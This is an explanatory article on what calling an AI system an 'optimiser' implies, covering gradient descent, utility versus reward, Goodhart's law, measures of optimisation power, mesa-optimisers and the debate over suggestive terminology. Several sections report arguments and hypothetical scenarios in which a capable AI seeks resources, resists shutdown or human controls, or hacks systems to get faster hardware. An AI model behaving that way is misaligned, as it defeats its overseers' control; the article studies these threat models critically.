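# Optimisers and maximisers: what the word "optimiser" implies about AI systems

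## Background: objective functions, training and utility

An optimiser, in the loosest sense, is anything that reliably brings about results that score well on some measure. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) apply the word to training algorithms, natural selection, chess engines, trained neural networks and hypothetical superintelligent machines. One argument based on the word is that an optimiser always wants more of whatever it optimises, so a very capable one would endanger humanity. The word draws on both the mathematics of optimisation and decision theory. The mathematics of optimisation, on which machine learning rests, deals with ways of finding good values of a function. Decision theory, used by philosophers and economists, deals with how an agent with preferences ought to choose. People in both fields talk of maximising, but they mean different things by it.

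### Objective functions and optima

An objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a score. The candidates may be numbers, bridge designs, or sets of weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds to an input. The essay *The ground of optimization* describes an optimisation problem as an objective function and a feasible region, the set of candidates among which to look for a solution. The feasible region is also called the search space. Whether high or low scores are better is a matter of convention. Machine learning mostly uses a loss, a score that is better the lower it is. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out that flipping the sign of the objective turns minimisation into maximisation.

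A global minimum is a candidate with the lowest score in the whole search space. A local minimum only has to score lower than its near neighbours. A small example shows how far apart the two can lie. Take the objective function

f(x) = x⁴ − 3x² + x

and let the search space be all the real numbers. The graph looks like a lopsided W, with two valleys on either side of a low hill whose top is near x = 0.17. The left valley is much the deeper.

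Gradient descent is the standard way to move down such a curve. It computes the slope at the current point, here 4x³ − 6x + 1, multiplies it by a small fixed number (the step size), subtracts the result from x, and repeats from the new point. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at x = 2, the slope is 21, so the first step leads to 1.79. The slope there is about 13, so the second step leads to about 1.66. The steps keep shrinking as the curve flattens, and after about sixty of them x has settled near 1.13, where f is about −1.07. From a start at x = −2, the same procedure settles near −1.30, where f is about −3.51.

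In both cases the procedure stops at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero and the rule therefore gives a step of length zero. The procedure uses only the slope at the current point, so the run that ended at 1.13 could not detect the far better score on the other side of the hill. Programmers usually add an explicit stopping rule as well. The program in *The ground of optimization*, which finds the square root of two by descending on (x² − 2)², stops once the slope is smaller than a hundred-millionth.

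The endpoint of a run depends on the starting point and the details of the algorithm. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the first step from x = 2 overshoots the hill and lands at −0.1, and the descent then finishes in the deeper valley. Neural network training can also escape a local minimum. The algorithm estimates the slope from a small random batch of data at each step, and the resulting noise can knock the weights out of the minimum, according to Dive into Deep Learning. Descent can also stall at points that are not minima, such as x = 0 on the curve x³, where the slope is zero although the curve is lower just to the left. Dive into Deep Learning says that nobody really needs the best solution, since local optima, and even approximations to them, are very useful.

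### What training adjusts

Training a neural network is descent of this kind, with the weights in place of x. The training algorithm is the procedure that changes the weights. The training signal is the loss or reward that the algorithm uses to calculate the change. The policy is the trained system, seen as a mapping from situations to actions, and the term does not imply that the system wants anything. In the double-well example, the algorithm is the descent rule, the signal comes from f, and the result is a number such as 1.13, which does not itself perform descent. A trained network is far more complex than a number and may well carry out searches when it runs, but being trained by descent does not establish whether it does.

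*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions, and gives a thermostat as the simplest case. At first the heater switches on and off at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, a reward for keeping the room near 70°F shapes the policy into a rule that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The finished rule depends only on temperature and does not include the reward that shaped it.

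Developers train language models in stages, and each stage adjusts the model's weights using a different signal. In pretraining, the signal is prediction error on text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is lower the more probability it gave to the token that came next. According to Lambert, pretraining usually uses between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. When given the start of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

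Reinforcement learning starts from such a model and adjusts the weights again, using scores for whole responses. In the textbook's chapter *Reinforcement learning*, the policy generates completions to prompts, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to take gradient steps. The reward model is itself a network, which developers have trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace it. In the standard version for chat models, an episode is one prompt and one completion, so the reward doesn't cover anything that happens after the reply.

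The objective function for this stage usually has a brake in it. Developers do not maximise expected reward alone but

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it began with. A larger β, Lambert explains, keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one gives the algorithm more freedom to chase reward.

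By 2026, training had more stages. Several developers now use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, each in its own domain, and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. Lambert counts nine specialists for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. No single objective function describes how such a model was trained.

Training also does not reach the best possible score on any one objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that what it calls the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", the belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective its developers specified, is always false in practice. The paper divides the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because a network of a given size cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample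 of the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best weights, often by design. The descent that settled at 1.13 has an optimisation error of about 2.44.

### Utility and reward

A utility function is a numerical representation of an agent's preferences. The preferences come first and the numbers record them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to construct the numbers with a choice of holidays. Suppose that someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how strongly, offer them a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the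 lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by its probability:

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

Bangkok, which the traveller likes exactly as well, therefore also has a utility of 0.75. A maximiser is an agent that picks the available option with the highest expected score. If the traveller maximises expected utility, they will turn down Bangkok for a lottery with a 0.8 chance of Cardiff, since the lottery's expected utility is 0.8 and Bangkok's is 0.75.

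The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and every choice stays the same. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, explains that most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure. Utility in this sense is not something an agent could accumulate. The preferences need not be selfish. A parent who would die to save a child ranks that outcome above surviving without the child, so the parent's utility function gives it the higher number.

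Reward is mathematically much like utility. The textbook objective in reinforcement learning is the expected value of the rewards a policy collects over an episode, and a designer who searches for the policy that maximises it treats reward as a decision theorist treats utility. But the designer wrote the ranking into that formula. Lambert also traces the two words to different origins, "reward" to experiments on conditioning in animals and "utility" to the theory of rational decision.

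*Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes a reward, which is an input to training, from a utility function, which describes an agent's preferences, whatever produced them. The training algorithm uses the reward between actions to update the weights, and the policy ordinarily chooses each action without access to it. The trained system may therefore pursue something other than the reward, if it pursues anything. The essay gives the example of an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red. In new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent might head competently for the red objects. A utility function that fitted its choices would then rank red things highly, although the reward was for reaching exits.

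A reward is usually also a stand-in for something that the designers cannot write down, such as a helpful answer. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone strongly optimises the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the effect in monetary policy, and Marilyn Strathern later gave it its general form, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts.

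*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which the training signal for legal reasoning models rewarded surface features of their answers. Over some 15,000 scorings, this signal rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward, which depended on correctness, stayed around zero. In other cases, optimising the measure makes performance on the true goal worse. Maier and colleagues report mathematical results on what determines which outcome occurs. Any candidate's score on the measure is its real merit plus an error, so selecting the very highest scores selects for high merit, large errors, or both. If extreme merit is more common than extreme error, optimisation continues to help. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the top scores come to consist mostly of error, and further optimisation first stops helping and then, in the worst regime, reduces real merit. Maier and colleagues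 add that nobody can tell beforehand where the turning point lies, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula.

### The argument in five steps

Objective functions, utility and Goodhart's law all feed the argument that a capable AI system would be dangerous because it is an optimiser. The parts of the case seldom appear together; Maier and colleagues remark that the literature rarely joins them into one chain. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

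1. AI systems are optimisers.
2. An optimiser has a score that it tries to maximise.
3. More score is always better, without limit.
4. More resources and more control bring more score.
5. So a sufficiently capable AI system would disempower humanity.

The fourth step is related to instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The fifth is supposed to follow because people hold resources that the system could use and might switch it off or retrain it, which would lower its score.

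Two recent papers defend versions of the later steps. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot specify exactly what they want and that training does not deliver exactly what they specify, so strong optimisation is likely to reach the point where the measure and the goal diverge. They add that as systems act more autonomously, the same pressure favours behaviour that keeps the system running and widens its options. It also favours resisting human controls, because these rule out some of the highest-scoring actions. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation to avoid an irreversible loss of control.

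*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) begins instead with an agent that aims to maximise the expected value of a proxy reward. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. It also finds that if the designers constrain the agent's capabilities tightly enough, there is some proxy with which the agent does better than the present state of affairs. The first paper uses "optimisation" chiefly for what training does to a model's weights, whereas this one uses it for what an agent does to the world.

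## Why writers on AI risk speak of optimisers

### Older uses of the word

Engineers and computer scientists spoke of optimisation long before anyone applied the word to dangerous machines. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* describes two of the older uses. In computer science, an optimisation algorithm is a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution to an optimisation problem. In operations research, the study of how to run factories, transport and other large undertakings efficiently, to optimise a process is to improve it until it suits some purpose. In Flint's example, an engineer might score a nail factory by its rate of production relative to the cost of its inputs, then look for changes that raise the score. The factory corresponds to the number x in a mathematical problem. Neither use implies that anyone or anything has a boundless desire.

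In machine learning the word is narrower still. The "optimizer" is the training algorithm, which a programmer chooses from several options when setting up a training run. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or descent on random batches of data, uses one fixed step size for all the weights. Adam, a popular alternative, keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. An optimiser in this sense is a short piece of arithmetic that stops running when training ends and is not part of the model people then use.

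### Yudkowsky's reasons

The use of "optimiser" in discussions of AI risk owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Near the start of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is about what a benevolent superintelligence should aim at, he warned that he was still writing "Artificial Intelligence" although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a wiki entry by Davis, Grognor and greenrd, explains that "artificial intelligence" can suggest something humanlike, whereas a device that was neither humanlike nor sentient could still change the future drastically and precisely.

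Yudkowsky explained the idea at length in a series of blog posts in 2008. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he came to it. He had been thinking about two things that produce complicated, well-adapted objects: natural selection, which is blind and works only through trials in reality, and human intelligence, which can look ahead and try things out in imagination. With only these two cases, he saw just the contrast between them. A third case came from a science-fiction story he was writing, which involved something like an "Outcome Pump", an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome happen by a physical effect reaching back through time. Because the outcome has to happen, the events that lead to it have to happen too. The device does not think and did not evolve, but like the other two it "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and this became his notion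 of an optimisation process.

Yudkowsky preferred to describe intelligence as optimisation rather than, as is more usual, the achievement of goals. "Goal" is a mentalistic word, he argued, and leads people to picture an agent that wants something. They then ask whether the machine will be wise enough to choose better goals, or will realise that its programmers meant something else. These questions sound sensible when asked about a person but make no sense when asked about an Outcome Pump. He thought the term "AI" had a related fault. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, and that "AI" is no more a natural class than the class of all things other than ducks.

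The new term also let writers avoid the question of whether a machine is really intelligent. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined someone insisting that an AI is merely mechanical while it outputs a series of actions that wipes out humanity. The outcome is the same whether or not that description is correct. But a system with only a weak ability to steer the future could do little harm or good.

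So Yudkowsky adopted the word partly to avoid implying that a system wants anything, and he applied it to things he did not regard as maximisers. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) treats natural selection and human intelligence as special cases of optimisation. It adds that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, so calling them optimisation processes is an approximation. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a 2004 mailing-list post, he described a Friendly AI as an optimisation process and said more bluntly that humans "don't run on expected utility at all".

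Yudkowsky also had reservations about the word "optimizer". In a comment on *Optimization*, Will pointed out that how good a car someone can build depends heavily on the society around them. A person with the same genes would hit very different targets in the early 1900s and today, and a capable mechanic stranded on a desert island might manage only a litter or a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that for this reason, and to cover natural selection, he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than "optimizer". Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science, so no single person or crew does it alone. He still used "optimizer" in the post itself, where he wrote that "an optimizer that exerts 20 bits of power" can hit a one-in-a-million target.

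A larger slip occurs towards the end of *My Naturalistic Awakening*. After introducing a process with no goals, Yudkowsky describes a machine that takes in sensory information, models what each action would lead to, applies a utility function to the outcomes and sends out motor instructions. With the corresponding utility function, he writes, the result would be "an optimizer that would steer the future anywhere". He adds that his own AI design of 1997 would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. The machine is a goal-directed agent, which is far more specific than natural selection or an Outcome Pump, but he uses the same word for it.

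A commenter called Roko objected at once. Roko wrote that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a future within a certain set, but that it doesn't follow that the agent has a utility function and always maximises its expected value. Roko gave the example of a program that outputs A, then B, then A again, forever. Another commenter answered that the program maximises a function worth 1 if A and B alternate and 0 otherwise. Roko replied that if the function may score whole histories of the world, every agent trivially maximises something, so the description excludes nothing. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that not all minds are good optimisers and that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximisers.

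### Optimisation measured in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure optimisation, first in *Optimization* and then in more detail in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which is a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. The other is a way of counting those outcomes. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Turning the fraction upside down and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the optimisation power in bits:

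optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

Each additional bit means that the process has hit a target half the size. Suppose a machine has a million possible designs, ranked from best to worst. A process that produces the design in 500,000th place has exerted one bit, and a random choice would do at least as well half the time. Producing the design in 50th place takes log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 50) = log₂(20,000), or about 14.3 bits. Producing the best design takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, which is the maximum for this problem.

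Suppose a system accepts any design in the top 50 and stops at the first one it finds. It ranks all 50 equally, so it scores 14.3 bits whichever one it finds. A second system prefers each design to all those ranked below it, searches for the best one, and has reached 50th place when its time runs out. It also scores 14.3 bits. The score measures how small a target each system hit, but not whether the system would have kept searching, or would have used more resources if someone had supplied them.

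The number of bits also doesn't depend on whether utility has an upper limit. The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so changing their utilities without changing their order has no effect. For example, a utility function that rises forever could be compressed to level off just below 1, and every process would still get the same number of bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats it as a weakness that the formula ignores the size of the gaps between utilities. Intuitively, getting the second best of three outcomes is a greater feat when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

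The post revises the measure to try to fix this problem. Utility is now counted up from the worst outcome, and the new measure is the share of the utility expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The fix fails because anyone can add an imaginary outcome that is horribly bad and has no chance of happening. Nearly all the expected utility, measured from that new low point, then comes from avoiding it. Every ordinary outcome avoids it, so the system gets almost no credit for anything else it achieves.

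Yudkowsky's standard example of an optimised object is a Toyota Corolla. A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a minute fraction of their possible arrangements would give a vehicle of any kind. Even shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always stop it working. The designers therefore found one of the rare arrangements that work. But faster, safer and more economical cars are possible, so he calls the Corolla "optimized" and yet "not optimal". On this account, a strong optimiser need not achieve, or even aim for, the best possible result.

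The measure depends on what a process prefers, which often nobody knows. Someone could toss a coin thirty times, declare that the resulting sequence was the coin's target, and credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation, because the chance of getting that sequence was one in 2³⁰. To rule this out, Yudkowsky asks whether assuming a preference makes a process easier to predict. It is much easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves, so it helps to think of Deep Blue as aiming at a win. Assuming a preference doesn't help with billiard balls, because nobody can predict where they will come to rest without working out the collisions on the way. It doesn't help with the thirty tosses either, because describing the supposed target takes as long as listing the tosses. A coin that always lands heads also fails the test, because "it always lands heads" is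 already a complete description.

By this standard, whether something counts as an optimiser depends partly on the observer, as Yudkowsky accepts. He writes that a powerful enough mind might not need to attribute aims to humans, because it could predict them as one predicts the moving parts of a machine.

Early commenters on both posts objected that the measure ignores effort. One wrote that if the number of trials, the time and the resources do not count, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A program that checks all million designs and picks the top one gets the full 19.9 bits. Another commenter compared a space with a single hill to a space of the same size with many hills. Finding the highest point earns the same score in both, though a search that always moves uphill will succeed in the first and often get stuck in the second.

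Yudkowsky answered the charge of ignoring effort by separating optimisation power from intelligence. He treats intelligence as efficient optimisation, measured by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. That is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though engineers cannot yet build a butterfly. To the objection about the hills, he replied that difficulty depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one kind of mind may be trivial for another. These replies keep the measure valid as a record of results, but they also mean that a large number of bits is not evidence of a clever search, or of any search inside the system.

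The choice of baseline causes more trouble. Counting all outcomes equally amounts to assuming that each would be equally likely without the optimiser. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure gives them very different scores. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the score is the same in both places if the list of possible outcomes is the same. The commenter's last case was a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home. That person gets the highest possible score, despite wanting little more, because every evening they reach the top of their own ranking.

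*Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with some of these cases by replacing the plain count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing. Optimisation power is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good. If a top-50 design would have turned up anyway one time in four, the system that produced it gets 2 bits instead of 14.3. The commenter still objected that working out the right default distribution is most of the problem. To know that a taco is less likely in the desert, one must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is what the measure was supposed to capture.

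### Optimising systems and their limits

Flint's essay defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. This definition doesn't rely on baselines or preferences. It also differs from Yudkowsky's approach, which looks at how improbable the result is rather than whether the system would still reach it if disturbed. A system is more robust if it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. It is retargetable if a microscopic change would make it move just as reliably towards some other target.

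Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps will correct the damage. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The essay counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, but that is too many. With the program's step size of 0.001, a new value anywhere between 0 and about 15.8 leads back to 1.414. A value of −3 leads to −1.414, whose square is also two. At exactly 0, the slope is zero and the program stops. From 30, the first step overshoots to about −78 and the next to about 1,800, and the estimates keep growing until the computer can no longer store them.

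A ball in a valley is an optimising system too. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone shoves it on the way down. But it is only slightly robust, because a fence halfway down will stop it. Flint then adds a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom, and the robot can lift the ball over the fence. The system with the robot is also retargetable. Flipping the sign of a few calculations in the robot's code would make it carry the ball to the highest point, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll uphill by itself. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since one cut wire may disable it. Flint sees a continuous scale of robustness between the bare ball and the ball with a robot, with no line at which optimisation begins.

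Flint's tree fits neither the picture of a tool nor that of an agent. It continues to grow towards its full size if someone strips some of its leaves, moves the soil about or cuts off a branch, and it can even sprout a new trunk after being felled. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Its DNA is not a separate optimiser, because every cell has a copy and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. A tree is also much harder to retarget than a robot, since changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. Its height is limited by how far it can move sugars up and down its trunk. The target set consists of full-grown trees, so a tree does not keep growing once it has reached that set.

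Bouncing billiard balls fail the test because a nudge changes where they end up. A satellite fails because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge gives it. Flint also excludes an AI system that identifies faces in images, a neural network that computes an answer in one pass and does not move the world towards any particular state. The computer that trained the network by gradient descent would qualify, so an optimising system can produce a system that is not an optimising system.

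Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had raised two awkward cases for earlier definitions. One is a bottle cap, which keeps water in. If there were a hundred water molecules, each equally likely to be inside or outside without a cap, keeping them all in would be one outcome among 2¹⁰⁰, so the cap would score 100 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Yudkowsky could reply that "a rigid lid" is a simpler description than "something that wants the water to stay in", as with the coin that always lands heads. Flint replies that the cap has no basin larger than its target. The water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to come back.

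Filan also asks whether a man's liver optimises his bank balance, since he would earn no money if it stopped working and there is little else it could do that would make him richer. Flint argues that this question has no answer. The man together with the economy around him is an optimising system, since he can overcome many obstacles to making money, and his liver is a necessary part of that system. Asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Flint concludes that questions of the form "is X an optimizer?" will not always have answers. Filan wanted a definition based on the algorithm inside the system. The term "mesa-optimizer" is an attempt at one, which Evan Hubinger applied on the podcast AXRP (2021) to a trained model that is itself doing optimisation.

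Flint insists that every basin has a boundary. A system pushed beyond it no longer returns, and Flint calls this dying. On this view, an existential catastrophe is life on Earth leaving its basin. A finite basin limits how much disturbance a system can survive, but it doesn't limit how much the system pursues. Flint notes in passing that the man making money has no natural stopping point, because a bank balance has no upper bound. The definition therefore applies equally to a tree that stops growing and a man who may never stop earning.

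A long review appended to the essay disputes how much the definition achieves. The reviewer points out that mathematicians already have the concept of an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin cannot change where it ends up. A more serious complaint is that the definition would count spreading bacteria, runaway global warming and a hypothetical collapse of the vacuum of space as optimising, though these are very different dangers that call for different remedies. According to the reviewer, the definition also misses the role of learning in AI, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball can roll down only the valley it is in.

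*Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people mostly feel they know one when they see it. Dovetail is willing to count even dull attractors, such as the ball in the valley, as optimisers, and reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting cases. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficulty.

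### The dispute over suggestive names

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) that this vocabulary had done real harm. The essay starts from an old memo, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which mocked programmers for giving hopeful names to pieces of code. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program is supposed to show. The memo advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

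Turner lists many AI safety terms that he thinks have the same fault, including "agents", "utility", "reward" and "optimization pressure". "Outer optimizer", a name for the training process, may suggest that the process has intentions and that more optimisation is always better, though it can make a network generalise worse. "Optimal" suggests the best possible result, when further training may only have stopped changing the network. In a footnote, Turner finds it strange that researchers worry about "goal-directed optimizers", cannot say exactly what these are, and set out to clear up the confusion. He thinks much of the case for AI accidents "comes down to a set of subtle word games".

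The most substantial reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher. Greenblatt agreed that many of the terms are suggestive and that this is bad, but denied that the case for risk depends on them, since people's use of misleading words is poor evidence that their arguments need those words. Greenblatt also thought that many particular arguments for accident risk were weak, but blamed sloppy reasoning or bad predictions rather than vocabulary. Greenblatt's example was a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which a capable AI system trained on reward seizes control from humans. Greenblatt wrote that the argument "would stand totally fine" if "reward" were replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed, because he thought that without the word "reward" it becomes harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals as the ones such a system would pursue.

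Some commenters thought that Turner was wrong to focus on words. One wrote that by "expectation" they meant a weighted average and nothing about anyone's inner life, and that they would rather people corrected faulty arguments than words. Turner replied that he had usually found the reasoning mistakes by talking to people, and that these mistakes matched the faults in the words. He estimated that such mistakes had led him to waste roughly 3,000 hours of work.

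Another commenter wanted people to use the word "optimize" less freely because it hides the questions of which feedback loop raises or lowers the quantity in question, where the loop runs, whether its effect changes over time, and what else it does. These questions have definite answers for the training of a neural network. The loop is gradient descent on the weights. It runs on the developer's computers for as long as training lasts, and its side effects include everything the network learns to do that nobody scored. The answers are much less clear for a trained model in use, and calling the AI an optimiser makes it easy to forget to look for them.

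Greenblatt's method of swapping words can also settle whether the simple argument works that AI systems are optimisers and therefore always want more. If "optimiser" means a training algorithm, the premise is that optimisers produce AI systems, and the limitless score is the loss. But the pretraining loss cannot fall below zero, and the algorithm stops when the developers stop it. In Yudkowsky's sense, the premise is that AI systems reach high-ranking outcomes, as the contented television watcher also does. In Flint's sense, it is that they return to their course after a disturbance, as a tree also does. None of these premises implies a desire for ever more, so Turner's charge is correct against this version of the argument. Cotra's scenario, however, describes how a system is trained and what that training might make it do, so someone who doubts it has to dispute that description, not just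 change the vocabulary.

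## Optimisers defined by internal search, and whether trained networks search

Yudkowsky's and Flint's definitions depend on what a system brings about, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by the algorithm running inside it. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

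Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches among possible weights, and so is a planning program, which compares possible plans. Filan's bottle cap isn't one, because its designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier generally isn't one either, because only its training involved a search.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

A trained network might nevertheless run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser. They call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search itself, taking "mesa" from a Greek word they chose as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the criterion the training algorithm uses to choose among models, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the model uses to choose among its own candidates. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion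 happened to produce good performance in training. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it.

The paper distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from watching the system. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, which echoes Roko's complaint that every agent trivially maximises something. A mesa-objective is part of the system's internal workings, so a researcher could in principle find it by examining the network.

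In 2019 nobody had found one, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in more advanced systems. Their chief reason for expecting them at all was that search copes well with variety. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few rules give perfect play, but no list of rules covers every chess position. They illustrate the point with a toy model. Suppose that a training algorithm can exert P bits of optimisation, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs entirely different behaviour. Producing a model that can exert x bits of its own, by searching when it runs, uses up f(x) of the P bits. The rest goes into tuning ready-made responses and has to be shared among the N situations, whereas the model can apply its whole search to whichever situation it meets. The total for each situation is therefore

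(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

If, for illustration, P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², then with 10 situations the total is greatest at x = 5, where tuning supplies 97.5 bits and search supplies 5. With 50 situations it is greatest at x = 25, where tuning supplies 7.5 bits and search supplies 25. The paper acknowledges that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The most doubtful is probably the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, since much of the value of neural networks comes from applying what they learn in one situation to others.

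Search is also compact. A program that can find a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce the general program even if the model only ever saw one maze. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network with a memory can store intermediate results, which makes a long search easier, and that a network trained to predict people may learn a way of weighing options that it can reuse.

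They also give reasons to expect that trained networks will not search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so training may never produce a complete one. A penalty on running time favours ready-made responses. Developers in 2019 also used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so most of the optimisation was likely to happen in training and leave behind a collection of finely tuned heuristics.

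### Solving a problem and acting on the world

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) distinguishes a system that solves a stated optimisation problem from one that pushes its environment in some direction. A linear program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under given constraints, searches without steering anything outside itself. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its actions in a learned table comes to steer its environment systematically, but it runs no search when it acts.

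Skalse, who co-wrote the mesa-optimiser paper, thought that some arguments about AI risk switch from one sense to the other. Skalse's example was a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software intended only as a tool. Bostrom suggests that a sophisticated enough program might plan its own search, and might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse could find no explanation of how the software, which was a powerful solver at the start of the passage, had become an agent by the end.

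One commenter answered that every solver is already an agent of a sort, because it is a physical machine that rearranges the matter it runs on. Skalse's post had anticipated this by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are different, and the harmless one might even be the better solver. Another commenter pointed out that a program looking for the shortest route between a set of cities gets all its feedback from inside the computer, so nothing favours changes to the outside world.

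Other commenters described how the change could happen. One suggested that a solver might search for the program that would give it the answer soonest. That search could consider a program that makes the computer emit radio signals, gets onto the internet through a nearby router, hacks a bank account and orders faster hardware. The commenter added that this route wouldn't be available if the solver ranked programs by a fixed estimate of their speed instead of their actual running time. Another commenter said that training can modify a model from outside, so it might produce a solver early on and an agent later.

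Both routes need something besides a stronger search. In the radio example, the candidates include programs that affect the outside world, and the score depends on what happens there. In the training example, the training process has to favour acting on the environment. A more powerful linear program solver meets none of these conditions, so Skalse was right that strength alone does not turn a solver into an agent. This is less reassuring about AI systems that developers deliberately train to carry out tasks in the world.

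### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) objects that the mesa-optimiser definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. In selection, such as training a neural network, a process can try any candidate, get a score for it and try again, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile follows a single path on which each step affects what it can do next, so it cannot try several routes and keep the best.

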